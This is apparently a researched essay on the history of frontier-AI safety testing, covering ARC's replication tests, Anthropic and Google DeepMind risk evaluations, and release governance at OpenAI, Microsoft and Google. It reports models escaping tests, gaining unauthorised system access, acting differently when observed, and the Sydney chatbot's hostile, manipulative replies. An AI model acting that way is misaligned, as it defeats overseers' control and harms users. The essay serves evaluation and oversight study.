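Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate, and that casual users of these models were very unlikely to get them close to it without fine-tuning. Because the study included GPT-4 as OpenAI had released it, it partly made up for ARC's lack of access before the launch. It confirmed OpenAI's original conclusion, but only months after the model's public release.

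The evidence is still fairly thin. With one attempt per task, a failure could reflect an unlucky choice of prompt, and the researchers thought that faults such as endless repetition might be sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The paper also has no results for people attempting the same tasks, so the claim that these tasks were easier than replication rests on the researchers' judgement.

The version of GPT-4 that ARC had tested before the launch was a weaker agent than the released one. With nearly the same scaffolding, it completed three fewer tasks. In its announcement of the study, ARC Evals suggested that OpenAI's fine-tuning might be the reason, even though OpenAI had been aiming for a more helpful and harmless model, not a better agent. Another possible explanation is that the released model could take in 32,000 tokens at a time, very roughly 24,000 words, while the pre-release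 model could take in only about 6,000 words.

Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests could rule out danger from the next generation of models, such as one trained with a hundred times as much effective computing power, unless developers also ran tests during training. They presented the study as a pilot for the kind of routine testing that *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had proposed in May 2023. Christiano had co-written that paper with researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere.

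### Whether the testing was itself safe

When OpenAI published the system card, ARC's test alarmed some readers. ARC had apparently told a powerful new model to gain resources and copy itself, then given it a server, money and contact with an unsuspecting member of the public. In online discussions, critics compared this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. One said it was like spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether a pandemic followed. The critics wanted ARC to use a computer with no internet connection. Most did not think GPT-4 was dangerous, but they worried about the precedent, because a model that could escape might do so during the test.

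ARC's defenders answered that many people at OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies had already been using GPT-4, with less supervision than ARC provided. A researcher had passed every message on to the TaskRabbit worker and could have stopped at any time. OpenAI was also about to release the model to the public, who would soon connect it to the internet themselves.

Christiano agreed that ARC had to handle the risk carefully, and more carefully still as models became more intelligent or if ARC began to fine-tune them. But he thought the evaluation was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release of GPT-4, let alone the training of GPT-5. He thought people were in far more danger from underestimating what models could do than from an accident during a test.

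This argument is convincing for GPT-4, but it is about relative risk and depends on the developer being about to release the model anyway. It would not justify the same test on a model that the developer might not release, or one that the testers had deliberately made more dangerous. Barnes recognised the second problem. She said that ARC Evals might in some cases be the main people fine-tuning models for harmful behaviour, and that it would then look for harmless equivalents, such as training a model to make snide remarks in its hidden reasoning and checking whether a developer's methods removed them. The team was also setting up a safety oversight board to which it would have to justify its experiments.

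The critics were right to worry about supervision in the longer run. ARC Evals accepted in *Managing risks of our own work* that a more capable agent might take harmful actions that looked innocent to the person watching, but it relied on the agents of 2023 being too weak to do this. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 began with agents escaping from a test.

ARC tightened its rules after the TaskRabbit run. In the follow-up study, the rules required researchers to stop an agent before it interacted with anyone who had not consented. Researchers approved every action in the browser but sometimes let the agent take several routine steps outside it unchecked.

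Publishing the results also carried a risk. About two weeks after the system card came out, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a popular program that turns GPT-4 into an agent. He told ARC Evals that the description of its trials had inspired him. The team thought someone would soon have built such a program anyway, since a similar project called LangChain had begun independently. It thought publishing more would probably reduce risk overall, but some of the study's reviewers disagreed, so it initially withheld full transcripts and some details of the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

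### Access in 2026

METR had much better terms by the time of its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. None of the four had a right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own confidential information or drop out without anyone being told. Few testers get this much access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that outside researchers often share a single, capped connection to a model and sometimes have only days to test it before release.

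## First work on biological weapons and other extreme risks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Around the time that ARC was testing Claude for autonomous replication, Anthropic began its own project on the risk of biological weapons. Researchers at Google DeepMind were probably already planning how a developer should test for catastrophic dangers in general. Both companies described this work only after GPT-4's release.

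### Anthropic's biology project

The main account of this work is Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July. Over the previous six months, Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, testing whether its model would give out harmful biological information.

The project started with threat models, descriptions of how somebody might use an AI model to do harm. The experts and Anthropic's staff worked out what information would be dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and reliable the answers would need to be. Reliability matters because a weapon-maker needs many correct answers, and a single bad one can ruin the work. A hypothetical model that is right 80% of the time would get ten independent questions all right only about 11% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time would do so about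 60% of the time. A model that seems too unreliable to be dangerous can therefore need only a modest improvement to become useful to an attacker.

The experts then probed the model through a secure interface built for the project, without the monitoring and enforcement tools Anthropic used on its public products. They had to learn to jailbreak the model, which suggests it still refused some requests and was not a "helpful-only" version. Anthropic then used what it had learned to build quantitative tests it could repeat on later models.

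Anthropic did not name the experts, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified their employer as Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, told a Senate forum that December that the firm had written several dozen questions for the tests, about the gaps in knowledge that a weapon-maker would have to fill (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). The firm asked each question at least ten times because a language model can give a different answer every time.

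The project was fairly deep for its time. If OpenAI's outside testers spent 500 to 2,000 hours on GPT-4, split evenly among 13 fields, each field got roughly 40 to 150 hours. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours on biology alone, though 150 hours is only about a month's full-time work for one person.

### When the project began

Anthropic gave no starting date for the work. Six months before the July announcement would be late January 2023, but "six months" is a round figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same figure when he testified to the Senate on 25 July. Casagrande wrote that Gryphon had worked with developers of language models since February, and that Anthropic had "originally approached" the firm to do the red teaming. Gryphon's tests for Anthropic probably began in February, although Casagrande did not give a date for that project.

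The project was therefore probably under way when Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, but if the experts worked at an even pace, they had completed only about 35 to 40 of their 150 hours by then. Anthropic introduced its biology safeguards after discovering the risk, so Claude probably launched without most of them.

### What the experts found

The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. It did so infrequently in most of the areas the experts studied, but often in some. Anthropic also found signs that larger models were more capable. The company thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than they could with the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small but growing fast.

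*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to senators, states that models could fill in some of the steps in making biological weapons that require specialised knowledge, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from recent progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all of these steps within two to three years. Anthropic had briefed US officials, who he said found the results disquieting.

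The best evidence for a trend came from Gryphon, which put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions of the models that simulated what had been available several months or a year earlier. The simulated earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought the same study a year earlier would probably have found little risk. These results are a reason to repeat such tests often, but they do not show that models would keep improving at the same rate.

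In response, Anthropic changed its training to help the model better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, partly through Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. It also added classifiers to filter out dangerous exchanges and built systems to identify and stop users who broke its rules. Anthropic reported that the training changes meaningfully reduced harmful answers but published no figures.

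### How strong the evidence was

The findings rested mainly on expert judgement. Anthropic had not yet measured how much faster someone could work with its model than with a search engine, though it called this a very important experiment to run repeatedly. OpenAI had made a rough comparison of this kind for GPT-4.

By December, Gryphon had helped the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, with a more direct test. Several teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. According to Casagrande, the teams with a model did significantly better on the operational parts of the plan but not on the science. He called the result preliminary because there were few teams, and said nobody had yet done a comparison large enough to settle the question.

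Some biosecurity experts doubted that information was the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, told Semafor that building a weapon requires several kinds of specialist and a lot of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory. This is compatible with Gryphon's findings, since a model could supply a great deal of information without turning a novice into a competent microbiologist. The disagreement is mostly about how much practical skill an attacker would need.

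Outsiders could not check Anthropic's results because the company kept the details secret and declined to tell Semafor more. The public evidence came from Anthropic, which was asking Congress for mandatory testing, and from a contractor it had hired.

The project also began before Anthropic had a dedicated team for it. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* described a single member of technical staff, a former British government official, who led the work and was "launching a new research team". Anthropic wrote this in reply to a British government request made before the country's AI summit, and the government published the replies on 27 October 2023 in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

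### Google DeepMind's plan for testing extreme risks

Google DeepMind's main contribution in the first half of 2023 was a plan set out in the paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published on 25 May. Toby Shevlane, a Google DeepMind researcher, led the work, and ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at the company. The others included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Paul Christiano of ARC, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two people from OpenAI. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable damage to the social and political order.

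The plan called for both dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. It listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- carrying out cyberattacks;
- deceiving people;
- persuading and manipulating people;
- gaining political influence through planning and strategy;
- obtaining weapons or helping to make new ones;
- making and adapting long plans with many steps;
- building other AI systems;
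- situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is in training, under test or in ordinary use;
- self-proliferation, which is roughly what ARC called autonomous replication.

Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, thought existing models could basically do the first two already. That overstated their ability to carry out cyberattacks, since GPT-4 had done badly at writing code to exploit flaws.

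Under the plan, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. The model would not need every ability itself, because a user or hired workers could supply some. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model would behave as intended.

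That evidence would be hard to get because a model that behaves well in a test may act differently when it has a real opportunity to do harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* therefore recommended testing models in many different settings and eventually studying their internal workings.

Test results were supposed to affect decisions at every stage:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models and tries to predict what the new one will be able to do.
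2. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, it pauses, changes the training method or trains a smaller model.
3. Before release, its own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors test the model. The developer uses their results to decide whether to release it and with what restrictions.
4. After release, it monitors how people use the model, tests significant updates and withdraws the model if necessary.

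To make pausing easier, developers would also have other work ready for computers left idle and avoid promising customers firm release dates. The paper suggested that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum period for testing, including the time given to outsiders. It also suggested an internal evaluation team, independent of the people building the model, that reported directly to the company's leaders.

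### What Google DeepMind was already doing

The paper cited ARC's trials of GPT-4 and Claude and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 as work already under way. Google DeepMind's own contribution was a set of projects on manipulation. One of these, led by Mary Phuong, was a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model talks to a person who does not know its aim and tries to get them to say a particular word. If the word was "umbrella", for example, the model might steer the conversation towards the weather. The game is harmless and easy to score, but getting someone to say a word is very different from getting them to commit a crime.

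The paper gave neither a start date nor results for these projects. It also did not name the model in the game, so it is unclear from the paper whether Google had tried the game on PaLM 2, the model that Bard used that year. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, wrote that important early work was "already underway" at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*, from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that co-hosted a discussion with Google DeepMind in July 2023, described developers as "currently attempting" to test for dangerous capabilities. These accounts are good evidence that Google DeepMind had people working on the problem by May, but weak evidence that it could have tested a model for all nine capabilities in March.

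### Google's results for Gemini

Google published results for a much wider set of dangers in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the family of models that replaced PaLM 2 in Bard. The report first appeared in December, but Google later revised it, and the results below may come from the revision.

| Danger | How Google tested for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Security puzzles, and finding flaws in code | Solved various entry-level puzzles, struggled with longer ones, and was poor at finding flaws |
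| Persuasion and deception | One-to-one conversations with people | Mixed, with some successes |
| Self-proliferation | Tasks such as acquiring resources | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Opportunities to modify the systems around it | Generally did not notice them without hints |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 50 hostile questions on each of the last three, judged by experts, and more than 360 chemistry questions | Unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

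Google used tests for two purposes. Development evaluations help the people building a model to improve it. Assurance evaluations help senior staff to review it, and a group outside the development team runs them with questions the developers have not seen. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) explained in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that this keeps developers from training a model to pass. Google's arrangement was an improvement on OpenAI's automated tests for GPT-4, which had focused on areas OpenAI was training the model to handle better. However, Google's testers and developers still worked for the same company.

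Much of the rest of Google's testing concerned ordinary harmful content. In one example, a user asked for a credible web page claiming that the Earth was flat. An earlier version of Bard, running on PaLM 2, wrote the page, while a version running on Gemini Pro objected and suggested making any such page clearly satirical. This is some evidence that Google's safeguards had improved, but the example did not involve weapons.

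Google DeepMind published the full account of its dangerous-capability tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in March 2024, ten months after the extreme-risks paper and a year after GPT-4's release. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the company's own safety researchers Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described the tests as the broadest set anyone had published. OpenAI had already published findings on several of the same dangers with GPT-4, but Google DeepMind's work was more systematic.

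Even then, the tests were fairly easy compared with a real attack. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from around the middle of 2024, Phuong warned that the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where success would justify drastic action. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by no more than three months but scored about 20% higher on most of the tests. When her team deliberately tried to get better results from the models, scores rose by roughly another 30% within a few weeks, which showed that the original scores had understated what the models could do.

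Shah and colleagues were nevertheless highly confident that their tests ruled out extreme risk from Gemini 1.5. The two views are compatible, because a model that fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one. If a model passes the easy version, the developer needs a harder test to tell whether it is dangerous.

Phuong's team also wanted to know how close a failing model was to success. A person would help the model by choosing the best of several options at each step, and the researchers would count the help in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of eight would count as three bits. If the model could not produce a good option, the researchers could show it a human solution and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it. They hoped the number of bits would fall steadily as models improved, so that they could predict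 when a model would succeed without help.

### Why the tests took so long

Google DeepMind did not report how many hours its tests took. Anthropic gave some figures in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023), and they suggest that even simple tests needed a surprising amount of skilled work.

One example was BBQ, a public set of multiple-choice questions used to measure social bias. Eight people created it over six months, putting in about two person-years of work. Anthropic spent months comparing it with similar tests before deciding it was a good measure. One of the company's best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to get it working.

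Some of Anthropic's models then got a perfect score of zero for bias. A colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not. Few organisations have someone who helped create a test available to catch this kind of mistake.

Anthropic had other problems with larger collections of tests. BIG-bench contained 204 tests by more than 450 contributors. Anthropic put significant engineering effort into installing it, but found bugs, could not run all the tests in a reasonable time and gave up on it. Stanford University ran another collection, HELM, for Anthropic, which saved engineering work. But HELM did not use Claude's text format, so its results were misleading. Testing a new model could also take months.

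Anthropic had also expected its work with ARC to be straightforward, but it had to provide full-time scientific and engineering help, which took people away from its own tests. ARC did not share all the details of its methods in advance, a sensible precaution for an independent tester. After reading the final report, Anthropic thought it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about those methods. ARC's independence therefore probably made its tests of Claude somewhat less thorough.

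Some tests related to national security required people with security clearances, who might not be allowed to tell Anthropic everything they found. Anthropic also worried that it might break the law if a model produced restricted information during a test. It wanted governments to protect such work legally and to spend more on the science of testing.

Models could write multiple-choice tests in minutes, but people still had to check them. Anthropic had an interest in stressing such difficulties because they made its expertise look more valuable, but its examples are specific, and several are embarrassing to the company.

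### The work in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's new group became its Frontier Red Team. The company's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described work on four model releases over the previous year. Claude had gone from solving less than a quarter of one set of security puzzles for high-school competitions to nearly all of them. It had also overtaken leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Anthropic did not yet think its models substantially increased the danger to national security, because even the best attack plan by a novice with access to a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

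Later that year the team published the kind of comparison that Anthropic had wanted in 2023. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and people using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

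Anthropic had already released Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. The release came about two years after Amodei gave senators his forecast of two to three years. The protections do not fully confirm that forecast, because Anthropic called them precautionary and a written plan does not show that someone could make a weapon.

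Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024 to test the argument about tacit knowledge. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Practical skill may therefore be less of a barrier than the sceptics thought, though the trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study.

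In May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced that Google DeepMind would set danger levels for particular abilities and use "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was getting close to them. The company planned to test again whenever it increased training computation sixfold or had fine-tuned a model for three months, according to *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024).

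*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that by July 2025 Google was testing for dangers in cybersecurity, weapons, AI research and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The list no longer included manipulation, the subject of Google DeepMind's early projects. Outside experts and a government body also tested models that had new abilities or performed much better than earlier ones. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside groups that tested Gemini 3.

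As models improved, the tests became more hazardous. The extreme-risks paper warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to a model actually spreading. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It planned to work with METR on an independent review.

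## Whether test results could delay a release

By March 2023 none of the three developers had published a rule on which test results would stop a launch. Managers decided case by case and in private. Outsiders know about these decisions mostly from company statements, insiders who talked to reporters and, since 2026, sworn testimony.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI built GPT-4, but Microsoft could put it into its own products, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to decide when a model was fit for use. In a paper for the British government's AI summit in autumn 2023, Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021, well before any law required them. The companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in a product. Staff then prepared documents for the board on the risks they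 had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft said that GPT-4 went through this process and that the company ran its own second review of each finished product.

This is good evidence that a procedure existed, but it comes from one of the two companies that ran it. Microsoft did not publish the thresholds or give an example of a model that the board had delayed. A threshold that triggers a review also does not determine what happens if the review goes badly.

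Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, gave a less flattering account in a recorded deposition for co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies they were worse in the period that included GPT-4. She also called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, which partly excuses the safety board. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and was hardly neutral, but she was under oath and had been responsible for overseeing the process she described.

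### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on users in India. People have disputed for years whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and whether the safety board had approved the trial.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, raised the matter in a New York Times article of June 2024 that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the trial used GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely. Kokotajlo acknowledged that his account was second-hand. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint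 in the article, and that Microsoft denied it.

Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's paper from a few months before his statement, which traced the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. Both accounts could be true if the companies had a review process before they had a body with that name. In that case, the board's authority in 2022 was vaguer than the paper suggests.

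Later evidence supports Kokotajlo. In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an account based on interviews with insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that account, says Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also reported the test in The New Yorker, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft at first denied the test and later confirmed it. If so, that settles the first question, because a company has little reason to confirm a false story that embarrasses it.

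Accounts still differ on OpenAI's part in the test. In Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against it and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The blogger thezvi, summarising Hagey in *OpenAI #12*, wrote that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch it. The board could not restrain Microsoft, the larger partner, in the first account, or OpenAI's own chief executive in the second. Either way, members of the public used GPT-4 before the board that was supposed to review it had agreed.

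The known harm from the test was some unpleasant conversations, and none of this shows that the test was dangerous. The episode matters because the same board would have had to stop a dangerous model.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had more power than the safety board. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, as they briefly did in November 2023, so in principle they could have stopped any release. But they relied largely on Altman to tell them what was happening.

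In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from Hagey's reporting, and the summaries of her work agree on it. Such a false assurance is serious even if the other two enhancements never reached users, because directors who believe a review has happened have no reason to ask for one.

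Toner also testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the directors being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of notice. Without notice, the directors could hardly have delayed the release. Both accounts are first-hand, from people who disagreed about much else in the case, and they fit Labenz's story of a director who had never used GPT-4.

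A third director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The same article counts the Indian test among the red flags that led to his dismissal. Toner said the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than any single event.

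The best evidence about the safety board's standing inside OpenAI concerns a slightly later model. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. According to AI Directory, she had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. Hagey tells much the same story about GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, so that was probably the model.

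Murati later founded a competing company, but she was describing conversations she took part in. Her testimony is partly reassuring, because by 2023 a senior executive who insisted on a review could get one. But it also suggests that people could still dispute whether a model had to be reviewed at all, two years after the companies had set up the process.

In 2024, OpenAI responded to Kokotajlo and other critics only in general terms. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

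### The new Bing

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. Neuron Makers recounts that Microsoft confirmed only in March that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. These users were therefore talking to a form of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI's only dated adversarial test of its own finished version took place on 10 March, a month after Bing's debut. The final weeks of OpenAI's six months of safety work overlapped with public use.

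Problems appeared within days. In a long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It was hostile to some other users. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations, at first to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

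Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice-president in charge of search, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce answers in "a tone that we did not intend". This makes sense because a language model predicts each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After a few strange replies, another becomes likely. Ending the conversation after five turns clears those earlier replies.

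Microsoft had tested the chatbot before launch. It said it had red-teamed the model extensively with OpenAI, then run numerous rounds of testing on the application itself. Some testers attacked the chatbot, while others used it without trying to cause problems, to see what would go wrong. But a user with no technical skill could find the fault that embarrassed the company by having a long and personal conversation with the chatbot. Testers may have stopped too soon. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had usually finished within four turns, so a test of similar length could easily have missed the fault too.

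Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but a user in India had apparently discovered them three months earlier. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that no one would listen and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those that users received in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, but described it as a feature based on "earlier models" that it had been testing in India since late 2020.

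Scott's argument is a poor defence of the launch. He was right in a narrow sense, because a live trial had found the fault and a laboratory had not, but the finding seems not to have reached anyone who could act on it. Ben Schmidt, the data designer who drew attention to the complaint, noted that the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta had no idea what was going on. A Semafor reporter forgave Microsoft's executives for not reading a few forum posts but found it bewildering that the company had missed such obvious flaws.

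The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. A newspaper's report of private discussions is weaker evidence than testimony, but this one resembles The New Yorker's account of what happened in India, in which Microsoft also ignored OpenAI's advice to hold back.

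The commercial pressure was explicit. In April 2023, a New York Times article based on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google quoted an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later. Microsoft did quickly fix its chatbot's problems in long conversations. Fixing problems after release was tolerable for a rude chatbot, but a company cannot take back instructions for making a weapon once a user has them.

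### Google's Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented Bing. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a Google language model, and at first only a small group of trusted testers could use it. Google had been slower than OpenAI to let the public use its chatbots. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused Microsoft of "forcing Google to abandon their own caution".

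In mid-February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard. On 21 March, when Bard opened to the public, he thanked 80,000 of them for helping. At two hours each, that would be 160,000 hours, at least 80 times what OpenAI's outside experts probably spent on GPT-4. The true total was surely lower, since many employees must have tried only a few questions. Most were also checking the quality of ordinary answers rather than testing, as a chemist might, whether Bard would help with nerve agents.

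Many Google employees who tested Bard were unhappy with its answers. After speaking to 18 current and former Google workers, Davey Alba and Julia Love reported in Bloomberg in April 2023 that one employee had called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving tips could kill. In February, in an internal message viewed by nearly 7,000 colleagues, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

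The more important objection came from within Google's Responsible Innovation group, whose job was to assess new products against the company's AI principles. The New York Times reported that two of the group's reviewers recommended in March against releasing Bard. According to the newspaper, their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Bloomberg independently reported that she had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready.

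Gennai disputed the motive, telling the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the list. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. A group of senior leaders from research, product and business then decided on a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and warnings to users.

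It is fairly certain that the reviewers objected and that Gennai changed their report, since two newspapers had separate sources and a reply accepted the central fact. It is impossible to judge whether she weakened the report without seeing both versions. Google had asked its review body to examine Bard, but Gennai, the body's director, said in her defence that it had no say in the decision that mattered. That decision had moved elsewhere because the product was called an experiment.

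The objections may have influenced how Google launched Bard. Google opened it to adults in the United States and Britain through a waiting list, and told users that the chatbot could be wrong. These precautions made it easier to withdraw the product if something went badly wrong. But Google launched Bard only six weeks after announcing it, and knew that its main competitor already had a chatbot on the market. Google as a whole, not DeepMind, made the decision to launch.

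### Anthropic's early Claude

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that says it kept a finished chatbot from the public. In its *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic said that it generally wished to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude to customers now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

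The first half of this is well supported. Anthropic described its chatbots in Bai and colleagues' paper of April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, when nobody had a reason to falsely claim to have been first. So Anthropic clearly had a capable assistant that it did not sell.

The evidence about Anthropic's reasons for the delay is weaker, because all of it comes from the company. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues at CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which discussed the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that makes a promise believable because it requires a sacrifice. *Decoding Intentions* compared the delay favourably with the release of ChatGPT, and the comparison annoyed Altman. But the paper interpreted Anthropic's account without verifying it.

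Anthropic may also have held Claude back because it was not ready to serve the public. In mid-2022 the company was about a year old and had little experience of doing so. Few people then expected a chatbot to attract a huge audience, so holding Claude back would have seemed a smaller sacrifice than it does now, after ChatGPT's success. Caution and lack of readiness probably both played a part, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

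Even if Anthropic's account is true, no test result delayed Claude's release. The company was worried about how a release would affect the race between developers, a danger OpenAI also asked its forecasters about. It released Claude once competitors had caught up, when its biology experts had probably done only about a quarter of their work. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up a commercial advantage, but it doesn't show what they would have done if a red team had reported an alarming result a week before the launch.

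### The first written rules

Anthropic published the first rule of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI was still working on its own, which Microsoft's paper for the summit called an "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy". In December, OpenAI released a trial version under a new name, the Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
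|---|---|---|
| Published | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy |
| When to test | At each fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to allow for better fine-tuning | At each twofold increase in effective computing power |
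| What stops a release | Reaching a danger level before the safeguards for that level are ready | A rating of "high" or "critical" in any category after safeguards |
| What stops further development | Lacking the security or safeguards the next level requires | A rating of "critical" after safeguards |

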